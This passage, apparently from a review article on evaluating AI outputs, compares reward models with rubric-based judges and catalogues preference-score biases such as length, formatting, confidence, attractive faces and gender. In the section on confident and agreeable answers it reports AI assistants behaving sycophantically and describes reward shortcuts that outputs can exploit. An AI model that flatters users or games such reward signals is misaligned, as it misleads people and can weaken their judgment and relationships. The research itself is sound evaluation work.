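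Fréchet audio distance applies the same calculation as FID to features of audio clips and has the same limitations. Speech researchers have long asked listeners to rate clips from 1 to 5 and averaged the ratings into a mean opinion score. Some have trained networks to predict that score. Like COMET, these networks learn from ratings of single outputs, so differences in how strictly listeners rate affect them too. A predictor trained on older synthetic voices, which had faults such as buzzing and clicks, could also miss the faults of newer ones, such as a cheerful tone in a sad sentence.

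## Do reward models track human judgment better than written criteria?

Written criteria are requirements listed in a rubric or checklist before the evaluation. A judge then scores the output on each one. They are a stronger alternative to reward models than ROUGE or FID are, because they can cover whatever matters for a task and show where an output lost points.

### How a rubric becomes a score

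Each criterion in a rubric has a weight. A judge decides whether the output meets each criterion, and the score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest total possible:

$$S = \frac{\sum_j w_j m_j}{\sum_j \max(w_j, 0)}$$

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and m_j is 1 if the output meets that criterion and 0 if not. In a plain checklist, every weight is 1. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so they count in the numerator but not the denominator. *RAR²* (2026), a paper on training models with rubrics, gives this formula. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of health conversations, scores answers the same way, as Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) explain in *JHealthBench-L*. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, and a system's overall score is its average across conversations.

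Suppose a user wants an email of under 100 words that tells colleagues a meeting has moved to 3 pm and asks them to reply by Friday. Answer A is friendly, neatly laid out and 150 words long, but it leaves out the deadline and attributes the change to a broken projector that the user never mentioned. Answer B gives the new time and asks for a reply by Friday in 40 plain words.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
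|---|---|---|---|
| States the new time | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks for a reply by Friday | 3 | No | Yes |
| Stays under 100 words | 2 | No | Yes |
| Invents a reason for the change | −4 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | **1/10** | **10/10** |

A reward model that has learned that people like warm, detailed answers might give A 2.1 and B 1.4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that predicts a 67 percent chance that a person prefers A. The rubric correctly ranks B higher, and the table shows why. But a third answer that reads "It's 3 pm now. Reply by Friday or don't bother coming" would also score 10/10, because no criterion covers tone. A reward model would probably score it well below B.

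Scoring with a rubric still requires a learned judge, usually a prompted language model, to decide questions such as whether an email invents a reason. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to mark answers against rubrics of six criteria, then checked 600 of its decisions by hand. They agreed with 90.9 percent of those decisions, weighted by importance, and most disagreements concerned softer qualities such as completeness and clarity.

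A small trained model can also do the marking. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts matched GPT-4o's marks 52 percent of the time. When Xie and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the verdict from the same model's internal state, agreement rose to 88 percent.

A judge can also give the same answer a different score the second time. *RAR²* repeated each judgment several times while training a model on HealthBench, and more than 40 percent of the signals from individual criteria were unstable.

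### Explicit requirements

Reward models do particularly badly when a request contains explicit requirements. For *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected 842 instructions with about five requirements each, such as a format, a length or a style. One language model wrote eight answers to each instruction, and annotators or scripts checked every answer against every requirement. An answer ranked above another only if it met all the requirements the other met and at least one more. Judges then ranked the answers, and Wen and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how well the judges' rankings agreed with the rankings based on requirements.

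| Judge | Without the checklist | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 0.609 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.513 | 0.572 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.456 | 0.519 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.270 | 0.422 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.054 | 0.238 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar reward model | 0.133 | – |
| RRM-32B, a generative reward model | 0.072 | – |

Skywork-Reward-V2 had the top score in Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 results, but its τ of 0.133 means it put only about 57 percent of pairs in the right order, where guessing would get 50. No dedicated reward model reached 0.2, not even one with 70 billion parameters, so small size can't fully explain the low scores.

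Most of the gap between Skywork-Reward-V2 and the best prompted judges comes from the judges rather than the checklist. Without a checklist, Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.513, or about 76 percent of pairs. The checklist added only 0.06 on average, and for single-message requests it slightly lowered the result, from 0.589 to 0.561. It helped much more when the requirements were spread over a conversation (0.460 to 0.599), and it helped weaker judges such as Llama 3.3 70B. The comparison is imperfect because judges compared answers in pairs without a checklist but marked each answer separately with one.

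The test also favors written criteria, because the checklists determine the correct ranking. Annotators removed pairs in which the answer that met fewer requirements was better written, so a preference for good writing shouldn't account for many of the reward models' errors. The low scores are therefore good evidence that reward models overlook requirements, but weaker evidence about how well they predict people's overall preferences. The scores also don't show how well reward models rank different systems, because all the answers to a given instruction came from the same system.

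### How well HealthBench's grader matches physicians

HealthBench uses GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge, to mark answers. Deciding whether an answer should have sent a patient to the emergency room takes judgment, unlike counting words, which a script can do. HealthBench therefore needed evidence that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians.

The check used 29,511 cases, each with a conversation, an answer and one criterion. Two to five physicians marked each case "met" or "not met". *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709 and agreed with physicians roughly as well as physicians agreed with each other.

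Macro-F1 measures accuracy, giving the two labels equal weight, and a perfect judge scores 1. Ordinary accuracy would be misleadingly high for a lenient judge. Physicians chose "met" 77 percent of the time, so a judge that always answered "met" would have an accuracy of 77 percent but a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

*MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on medical language models, repeated the check with another judge, Gemma-4-31B. It scored 0.698, while physicians scored 0.672 when each one's marks were compared with those of colleagues on the same cases. So two quite different models can mark these criteria about as consistently as a physician. But the check covers only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. It doesn't measure how well the judges mark the HealthBench criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations.

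Physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the cases, so even a specific written criterion leaves room for disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in the marks, so strict and lenient marking was not the main cause. The criterion explained 15.8 percent, and the remaining 81.8 percent came from neither, which suggests that the marks depended mostly on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer test conversations would therefore help somewhat, but missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

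### When the criteria are wrong

A judge can apply every criterion in a rubric correctly and still produce a bad score if the rubric omits a relevant quality, counts one twice, or rewards one it should penalize.

Written criteria can penalize accurate answers when they are reused in a new setting. Hisada and colleagues had physicians adapt 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan and compared the result with a machine translation. One original criterion concerned the ingredients of a cough syrup, and it would have penalized an accurate statement about a Japanese product's ingredients if a translator had changed only the drug's name. Among the criteria that the adaptation changed, 17.7 percent of the judge's verdicts differed between the two versions, compared with 7.3 percent when the judge graded the same material twice. The ranking of 18 language models changed much less. About 14 of the 153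 pairs of models switched places (τ = 0.817), so many of the errors on single criteria seem to have cancelled out.

Rubrics written by language models often contain redundant criteria. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) randomly deleted criteria from an existing collection in which most rubrics had at least seven, then retrained a judge on what was left. Its accuracy changed by at most 0.42 percentage points, which means many of the criteria added almost nothing. Redundant criteria can also distort scores, because if a rubric lists "clear" and "easy to follow" separately, a weighted sum counts the same fault twice.

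The most serious problem is that language models often write rubrics that miss what people care about. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers, and in many pairs the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts who hadn't seen the answers wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request. These include requirements that the request only implies, such as avoiding jargon when explaining blockchain to someone's grandparents.

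Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of judging these pairs in *Support Vector Rubrics*. Every method in the table except the reward model uses the language model GPT-OSS-120B as the judge.

| Method | Accuracy on RubricBench |
|---|---|
| Judge with no criteria | 55.2% |
| Judge with criteria it wrote itself | 59.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% |
| Judge with criteria learned from preferences | 82.8% |
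| Judge with human-written criteria | 83.1% |

Human-written criteria beat the reward model by 22 points, but criteria that the judge wrote itself did slightly worse than the reward model. GPT-5.4, a stronger judge, scored 61.1 percent without its own criteria and 60.3 percent with them. The benchmark's designers deliberately made it difficult for reward models by keeping pairs in which superficial features mislead, so the 22-point gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

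Sun and colleagues think self-written rubrics fail because they describe good answers in general. "Clear and complete" fits almost any decent answer, so it doesn't help to choose between two of them. Human rubrics more often name what separates a good answer from a tempting bad one, such as a safety warning that the bad one lacks.

In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) measured how much rubric quality matters. They trained two 8-billion-parameter judges and tested them on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is written in the more appealing style. Most self-written rubrics barely changed the judges' confidence. The researchers then had GPT-5 sort the rubrics by quality and took 300 cases that had both a good and a bad one. Good rubrics raised one judge's accuracy from 61.0 to 74.7 percent, and bad ones lowered it to 49.3. The other judge started at 50.3 percent and scored 58.5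 with good rubrics and 39.6 with bad ones. Part of this effect comes from the sorting itself, because GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the other one. But the drop below the starting point shows that a bad rubric can be worse than none. Kawabata and Sugawara therefore trained a judge to decide first whether a rubric is helpful, and to ignore it if not.

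Human-written rubrics aren't necessarily good either. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared three kinds of rubrics for long answers to research questions. The human-written rubrics won 28 percent of their matches, rubrics that a language model wrote from its own knowledge won 40 percent, and the paper's own rubrics won 70 percent.

Reward models can match human preferences better than written criteria on everyday chat. In *CSPF*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested reward models and two small rubric-based judges on Chatbot Arena votes. Skywork-Reward-V2 picked the winner 60.4 percent of the time, while the rubric-based judges did so 58.3 and 56.2 percent of the time. The gap was wider on the human preferences in PPE, Frick and colleagues' benchmark, where Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 67.6 percent and the judges scored 57.2 and 54.7. The rubric-based judges had only 7 and 8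 billion parameters, so the comparison is fair for someone with a small computing budget but doesn't show that reward models would beat a leading general model with a good rubric.

### Getting the criteria from preferences

People often find it easier to choose between two outputs than to explain the choice. Several methods therefore start with the choices and work backwards to the criteria. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* does this for images, without training any network:

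1. A vision-language model receives a prompt, two images and the choice a person made between them. It writes five candidate rubrics that explain the choice.
2. In a separate step, the model checks whether each rubric leads back to the person's choice.
3. If a rubric fails, the model rewrites it and tries again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it discards the rubric.
4. A language model merges the surviving rubrics from all the pairs into one, grouping related criteria.
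5. The judge receives this merged rubric along with every new pair of images.

The check in the second step is fairly weak. A rubric that rewards "the picture with the red scarf" could pass on its own pair and be useless elsewhere, so the method relies heavily on the merging step to produce criteria that apply more widely.

The method still improved every judge in the paper. On the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 75.1 to 78.9 percent, GPT-5 from 70.5 to 74.7 and the small Qwen3-VL-8B from 57.6 to 62.7. On HPSv3's own test set, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the rubric reached 78.3 percent, just ahead of HPSv3.

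The rubrics also made verdicts less dependent on the order of the images. Without a rubric, the gap between a judge's preferences in the two orders was 30.2 to 34.6. Rubrics that a model wrote without human guidance only reduced the gap to 27.8 to 31.6, while rubrics guided by human choices reduced it to about 9 or 10.

*Support Vector Rubrics*, the method behind the 82.8 percent in the table above, also trains the weights. A language model compares the preferred and rejected answers in a large preference dataset and proposes criteria that distinguish them, and these go into a shared bank. A small network then learns which criteria suit which prompts, and the system learns a weight for each criterion. Sun and colleagues look for pairs that the system ranks wrongly or barely gets right, add criteria for those, and repeat the process. For a new prompt, the system selects six criteria from the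 bank before it sees any answers.

The system trains mainly on the Bradley-Terry loss, but replaces the score difference with the weighted margin by which the criteria favor the preferred answer. It is in effect a reward model that takes marks on written criteria as inputs, so a person can see which criteria decided a verdict. It nearly matched human-written rubrics overall but was weaker on safety, at 83.8 percent against 92.5. Familiar data may also partly explain the near-tie, because the system trained on HelpSteer3, one of the datasets from which RubricBench took its pairs. The researchers removed examples with overlapping text, but the system could still have learned the HelpSteer3 annotators' standards.

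Most teams don't have thousands of human preferences for a new product. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works with fewer than 100 human signals, such as ratings or thumbs up and down. A language model first generates 17 candidate metrics for the task, most of which prompt a language model to judge outputs against a single criterion or a rubric. A search then picks the most relevant metrics from these and a bank of 48 existing ones, which includes reward models. Next, a regression finds the combination that best predicts the human signals. The method keeps the strongest few metrics and reports their weights. In the paper's travel-planning example, the final five metrics included a reward model and criteria such as local culture and accommodation.

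The table shows Kendall's τ between each method's scores and human feedback, with Qwen3-32B as the language model for the last two columns.

| Task | Best existing metric | Network trained on the feedback | Prompted judge | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.246 | 0.076 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.327 | 0.039 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 0.193 | 0.054 | 0.272 | 0.382 |
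| Code suggestions | 0.138 | 0.049 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans | 0.074 | 0.223 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

AutoMetrics came first on all five tasks, though barely on helpfulness and code. The product-description dataset has just 100 examples, and a network trained directly on its feedback learned almost nothing. With so little data, using people's feedback to choose and weight criteria works much better than training a scorer on it.

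The method isn't reliable on every task. When Ryan and colleagues replaced Qwen3-32B with GPT-4o-mini, the method's correlation for travel plans fell to −0.034, while simply prompting GPT-4o-mini to act as a judge gave 0.199. That dataset has only 72 examples, and results varied widely between runs.

### Which tasks suit which method

Some tasks need neither kind of score to establish correctness, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests or a proof that a computer can check line by line. A learned judge could only add errors to those results, but it may still be useful for things the tests don't cover, such as whether another programmer can read the code.

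Written criteria suit a task better than a general reward model when the requirements are explicit but a program can't check them all. They work best when each criterion is concrete. In IF-RewardBench, judges were better at marking numerical and format requirements than requirements about style or social situation. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found a similar pattern when five language models and three people marked the same answers to questions about culture. On a rubric for task quality, agreement between models and people was 88 percent as high as agreement among the people. On two more subjective rubrics, it was only 58 and 66 percent as high.

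For matters of taste, people's choices contain information that is hard to put into criteria. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) collected 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, matched so that neither text in a pair was longer or contained more errors. Scalar reward models and prompted judges did poorly, but generative reward models that wrote out their reasoning reached 81.8 percent accuracy. Fein and colleagues had found that writing out reasons first lowered accuracy on Reddit stories, so it is unclear whether doing so helps models judge fiction. In both studies, however, the most accurate judges had learned from preference data.

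Preference data has its own limit when tastes differ. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested seven reward models whose RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 59.0 to 84.1 percent. On everyday subjective requests, all seven scored between 60.0 and 68.7 percent. The paper attributes this to people splitting roughly 70 to 30 on such requests, which caps any single score at about 70 percent. If a user writes down "short, no jokes, British spelling", a judge has information about that user that other people's votes don't contain.

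## What do preference scores reward besides quality?

Reward models can also reward things that have little to do with quality, for three main reasons. First, people have biases, such as favoring attractive faces, and a well-trained model reproduces them. Second, a model can learn shortcuts that people don't use, because some easily detected feature, such as length, happened to accompany the better answers in its training data. Third, developers almost always build a reward model from an existing language or vision model, so it starts with biases that didn't come from the preference labels.

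More varied preference data can help reduce a reward model's reliance on shortcuts and its inherited biases. But collecting more choices from the same people teaches the model to copy their own biases more accurately.

### Attractive faces

The clearest example of a bias that comes from human raters is a preference for attractive faces. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 participants to rank 20 sets of four faces described as AI-generated, although half were real photographs from a standard dataset of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". Participants also rated how attractive, trustworthy and familiar each face looked, from 0 to 100.

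Image generators make mistakes, such as a melted ear, that make a face look both badly made and unattractive. To rule out this effect, Mannering and colleagues compared only the two real photographs in each set. Participants still tended to give the higher rank to the person they found more attractive, under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic one (p = 0.0006). The effect was smaller under the fidelity instruction (p = 0.028 for the difference). However, the same participants supplied the rankings and the attractiveness ratings, and photographs differ in lighting and sharpness, so a flattering photograph could have done well on both.

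Mannering and colleagues used the participants' rankings to simulate how this bias could affect a leaderboard. They treated the less attractive real photographs (average attractiveness rating 34) as one system and the more attractive generated faces (average 68) as another. After 10,000 simulated runs, the generated faces led by about 124 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. That lead corresponds to winning about 67 percent of direct comparisons.

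The opposite test compared the more attractive real photographs with the less attractive generated faces. The real photographs led by only 12 points, but the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller, 10 points instead of 34. A straight line through the two results would put the generated faces about 19 points ahead at equal attractiveness, so attractiveness probably explains most but not all of their 124-point lead in the first test. The selection was deliberately extreme. No public leaderboard compares one company's least attractive faces with another's most attractive, and most prompts don't ask for a portrait.

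Reward models showed the same bias toward attractive faces. Mannering and colleagues took 100 photographs and used an editing network to strengthen or weaken one of 40 attributes at a time, such as pale skin, a pointy nose or attractiveness. They then scored the 16,000 edited images with the caption "a photo of a face". Attractiveness correlated with the score more strongly than any other attribute for four of the five preference-trained scorers, with correlations of 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. It wasn't among the five strongest attributes for CLIP, the network that several of these scorers were built from. This suggests that the bias came from the preference data.

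ImageReward was the exception, at 0.30. Its annotators had instructions to rank images by fidelity, match with the prompt and harmlessness, whereas the users who supplied PickScore's data picked whichever image they preferred. This difference is consistent with the effect of wording in the user study, but one scorer out of five is weak evidence.

The bias is weaker in ordinary use, where images differ in many ways at once. For the four most affected scorers, the correlation between score and attractiveness ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 on faces from five generators, each scored with the prompt that produced it. At 0.35, attractiveness accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in scores. That can still produce odd results in individual cases, such as a pair in which an attractive face from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) outscored an unattractive one from GPT-Image-2, a much stronger model from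 2026, on all four scorers that Mannering and colleagues show.

High agreement with people doesn't show that a score measures quality. If people choose a face partly because it is attractive, a reward model that does the same will match their choices more often than one that ignores attractiveness. Mannering and colleagues largely removed this bias by adjusting each score for the face's predicted attractiveness. For one generator, this lowered the correlation between HPSv3's scores and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. But the corrected scorer could easily look worse than the original on a test of agreement with human choices.

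An advertiser who wants to know which picture people will like may not consider this a bias. The score is misleading only when someone treats it as evidence that a system renders faces more accurately or follows prompts better.

### Confident and agreeable answers

In text, tone can have a similar effect. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) describes an experiment with outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity. People preferred the more assertive outputs, and assertiveness distorted their judgments of how many errors an output contained. Their overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency.

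In the same year, Sharma and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They found that people in Anthropic's HH data were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). According to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), they also found sycophantic behavior in all five AI assistants they tested and thought that preference data was partly responsible.

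*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) later measured how such responses affect the people who rate them. People rated sycophantic responses 0.38 points higher for quality (standard error 0.09) and trusted the AI more. They also became surer that they had been right in a conflict with another person (by 1.08 points) and less inclined to repair the relationship (by 0.53 points). A reward model trained on these quality ratings would learn to score sycophantic responses higher, even though they made people less willing to reconcile.

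Current reward models favor confident answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, on knowledge and reasoning questions. They added the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. An accurate scorer should rank plain correct answers first, followed by hedged correct, hedged wrong, and plain wrong ones. All five models scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer contained a hedge, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent.

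A benchmark that used these scorers would penalize a system for expressing even justified doubt. Fein and colleagues' test didn't include human raters, so it can't show how much of the models' preference for confidence came from people. The 2023 experiment suggests that at least some of it did.

### Length, formatting and other shortcuts

Reward models learn shortcuts because preference data rarely shows why someone chose an answer. If longer answers usually explain more, a model can fit the data by rewarding explanation, length or some mixture of the two. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that many different reward functions can fit the same comparisons, however many there are. Comparisons that separate length from explanation help, such as pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

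Simple features of an answer can help a model predict which answers people prefer. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on the HH data and then added four measurements: an answer's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal. The models' scores for telling preferred from rejected answers rose from below 0.74 to as high as 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

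Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured how easily such features mislead a judge. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs of answers with a known human preference. In the test for length bias, for example, a language model lengthens the worse answer and shortens the better one while trying to keep the content the same. A second model checks that the better answer is still better. The score is the percentage of a judge's originally correct verdicts that become wrong. The table shows this score for three reward models and two prompted judges.

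| Judge | Length | Attractive formatting | Confident tone | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 38.2% | 35.2% | 20.7% | 19.8% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 21.4% | 50.2% | 28.1% | 16.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 8.1% |
| o4-mini, prompted | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 14.8% |

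Zhou and colleagues tested seven reward models. Formatting misled them in 20 to 50 percent of cases, depending on the model, and length in 12.5 to 38 percent. An ordinary accuracy test would have rated two of the models as almost equal, at 83.0 and 83.1 percent on the original pairs, but across all the biases tested, the first lost 11.4 percent of its correct verdicts and the second lost 23.3 percent. The Skywork models were misled least often, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to larger and better-filtered training data.

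These percentages count only the verdicts that changed from right to wrong, which makes the best reward models look more biased than they are. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, rewriting turned 288 correct verdicts wrong but also turned 243 wrong verdicts right. Its accuracy fell only from 83.0 to 81.5 percent, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.056). For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old prompted judge, the counts were 1,087 and 118, which is clear evidence of bias.

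Reward models can also be biased against long answers. Fein and colleagues compared reward models on school math problems, pairing wrong answers of about 184 words with correct answers that were either about 171 words or padded to about 477. An older model did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths but often chose the correct answer when it was padded, so it was rewarding the padding. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded, sometimes choosing the shorter wrong answer. Their developers had filtered the training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

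None of this shows whether a judge's preference for length comes from people. To find out, researchers have to compare human and judge preferences on the same outputs. For example, when labelers shortened summaries for Stiennon and colleagues, other people preferred the shorter version more often than the reward model did, so the model had not simply reproduced human preferences.

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison of this kind in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*. They took about 500 choices by software developers in each of three settings: completing code, editing it and discussing it in a chat. Thirteen judges chose between the same outputs. A language model marked each pair on criteria such as clarity and error handling, and the researchers used a regression to estimate how much weight the developers and each judge gave each criterion.

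Judges and developers differed significantly on eight criteria. In chat, judges preferred longer explanations of the code while developers preferred shorter ones, and judges gave too little weight to details specific to the developer's problem. In code completion, judges gave too much weight to whether the code worked and too little to whether it was clear. Even the best judge in each setting scored only 6 to 18 points above guessing, excluding cases where its verdict changed when the two outputs were swapped.

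Developers' choices are hard to predict. On a sample of 30 examples per setting, the majority vote of several annotators matched the developer's choice 67 to 83 percent of the time. The study mostly covers prompted and fine-tuned judges that write out a verdict. It included only two scalar reward models, both small, which were right 46 to 61 percent of the time. The judges may have learned their preference for long explanations faithfully from labelers who weren't programmers and needed the explanation, so it may not be purely a shortcut.

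A bias towards one language model's style would damage a leaderboard more than a general bias towards length, because it directly favors one competitor. Fein and colleagues found that reward models raise or lower an answer's score according to how closely it resembles particular models' writing, and that this sensitivity was harder to remove than length bias. They also cite Malik and colleagues' finding that reward models rank answers from their own base model's family slightly higher on average.

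### What the base model brings along

A reward model starts with what its base language model learned in pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this includes values. They gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every entry in its vocabulary as a possible answer. Some of the models were built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama.

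An earlier study found that a Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. To measure such differences, Christian and colleagues used psychologists' lists of words for agency, such as "success" and "capability", and for communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". Across 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing instead of the greatest, Llama-based models consistently favored agency words more than Gemma-based models did, and communion words less. The difference was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

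Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models both favored communion words over agency words, but the Gemma-based models did so more strongly. Their ten highest-scoring answers included on average five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama-based models. The same contrast appeared in the probabilities that the original Gemma and Llama models gave to these words before any preference training.

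Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings, to see whether preference training would remove the gap. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. With about 100,000 pairs or more, it mostly closed. But models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. In another team's models, a large gap between Llama and Gemma remained after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team used a training method designed to preserve the base model's language abilities, which may have preserved its values too.

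This is probably because few people who compare two recipes or two pieces of code reveal anything about how they value freedom and love. Their comparisons therefore give preference training little information that would change what the base model already contains about those values.

One-word answers to a philosophical question are very different from what a typical benchmark asks for, and Christian and colleagues didn't test whether the base model changes the order of systems on a leaderboard. The effect would most likely appear on requests for personal advice. If a user asks whether to take a better job far from their parents, one system might stress the career and another the family, and the choice of base model could affect which answer scores higher.

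### When people want different things

Even a reward model with no shortcuts and no inherited values would have to give one score to an output that some people love and others dislike.

Suppose that 60 percent of people want short, blunt answers and 40 percent want long, gentle ones. Answer A is short and answer B is long, and each person picks the style they like 95 percent of the time. A reward model trained only on the larger group would score A 2.94 points above B, and one trained only on the smaller group would score B 2.94 points above A. If both groups label the data, the share of choices that go to A is

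$$0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.05 = 0.59$$

and the reward model puts A ahead by log(0.59/0.41), or 0.36 points. It would learn exactly the same difference if everyone were close to indifferent and picked A 59 percent of the time. If people are indifferent, it hardly matters which answer a system gives. If they are split, a system that always answers like A will annoy 40 percent of its users, and the score contains no trace of this.

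A benchmark that counts wins hides the split among labelers, because A outscores B every time. If the developers had recruited labelers in the opposite proportions, B would have won every time. The makeup of a labeling pool, such as the roughly 40 screened contractors used by Ouyang and colleagues, can therefore unintentionally determine a ranking.

Real disagreement partly reflects stable personal taste, as a study of image preferences shows. In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to score images on a small set of visual dimensions derived from about 500 attributes, such as art style, color palette and mood. An image's score for a given user is the sum of its dimension scores, each multiplied by that user's weight for the dimension. The method fits these weights to the user's past choices with the Bradley-Terry model, and keeps them close to the average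 of all users when the user has made few choices.

Bai and colleagues compared personal weights with a single set of weights for everyone, using 631 users of Kirstain and colleagues' image app. For users with 31 to 60 past choices, personal weights predicted 77.1 percent of new choices correctly, while the shared weights predicted 69.3 percent. Some of what looks like noise in an ordinary reward model is therefore predictable from who is choosing. The gain may be somewhat overstated if pairs from the same session, which often share an image, ended up in both the training and test data.

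Results for text are less encouraging but harder to interpret. For *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each of 2,830 questions. One followed criteria specific to the person asking, and the other deliberately avoided them. Human checkers rated both kinds of answer highly for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. Gemini 3 Flash was also the most accurate judge, picking the answer that suited the user in 72 to 76 percent of cases, depending on the subject. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B did so in 67 to 72 percent. Reward models trained specifically for personalization did worse, and one was at chance.

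In the main test, however, most of the judges received no information about the user. They still scored above 50 percent, which shows that the personally suitable answer also tended to have more general appeal. Human raters also found the suitable answers more helpful, giving them an average of about 4.9 out of 5, compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the others. The personalized models were at a disadvantage because they normally learn from several questions per user, and the dataset contains only one. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that personalized reward models don't work, though it is good evidence that a general score misses many individual needs.

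### Gender and ethnicity

Scores can also depend on who appears in an image. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced gender and ethnicity preferences from preference data to image scorers and then to video generators. They first compared pairs of images, one showing a man and the other a woman doing the same activity. In HPDv2, the dataset behind the scorer HPSv2.0, people favored men in 18 of 26 activities. In Kirstain and colleagues' data, people favored women in 11 of 18. These counts are weak evidence on their own, since 18 coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 7 about half the time.

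The scorers' results are clearer because Cai and colleagues could control the images. They used the image generator FLUX to make 100 pictures for each combination of activity, gender and ethnicity, then scored them against prompts that didn't specify gender or ethnicity, such as "a person baking cookies". CLIP, the starting point for all three scorers, scored women 0.07 standard deviations higher than men. HPSv2.0 scored men 0.60 higher, while HPSv2.1 scored women 0.10 higher and PickScore scored them 0.12 higher. HPSv2.0's much higher scores for men must therefore have come from its preference training. The scorers showed only small differences between ethnic groups.

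Training a video generator with such scorers can change who appears in its videos. Cai and colleagues started with a model that showed men about 90 percent of the time when the prompt named an ethnicity but not a gender. Training with HPSv2.0 raised that share to about 96 percent, while training with PickScore lowered it to about 69 percent and with HPSv2.1 to about 61 percent. PickScore and HPSv2.1 lean slightly towards women, so they made this model's output more balanced, but they would skew a model that was already balanced.

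For text, Zhou and colleagues tested identity cues by adding a statement such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" to the start of the better answer. This reversed 15 to 35 percent of the reward models' correct judgments for gender cues and 18 to 55 percent for race cues. However, such a statement is out of place in most answers, and a judge might reasonably mark down any irrelevant opening. Without a comparison to an equally irrelevant sentence, such as one about the weather, the test can't distinguish prejudice from a penalty for irrelevance.

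### Are criteria or human panels more neutral?

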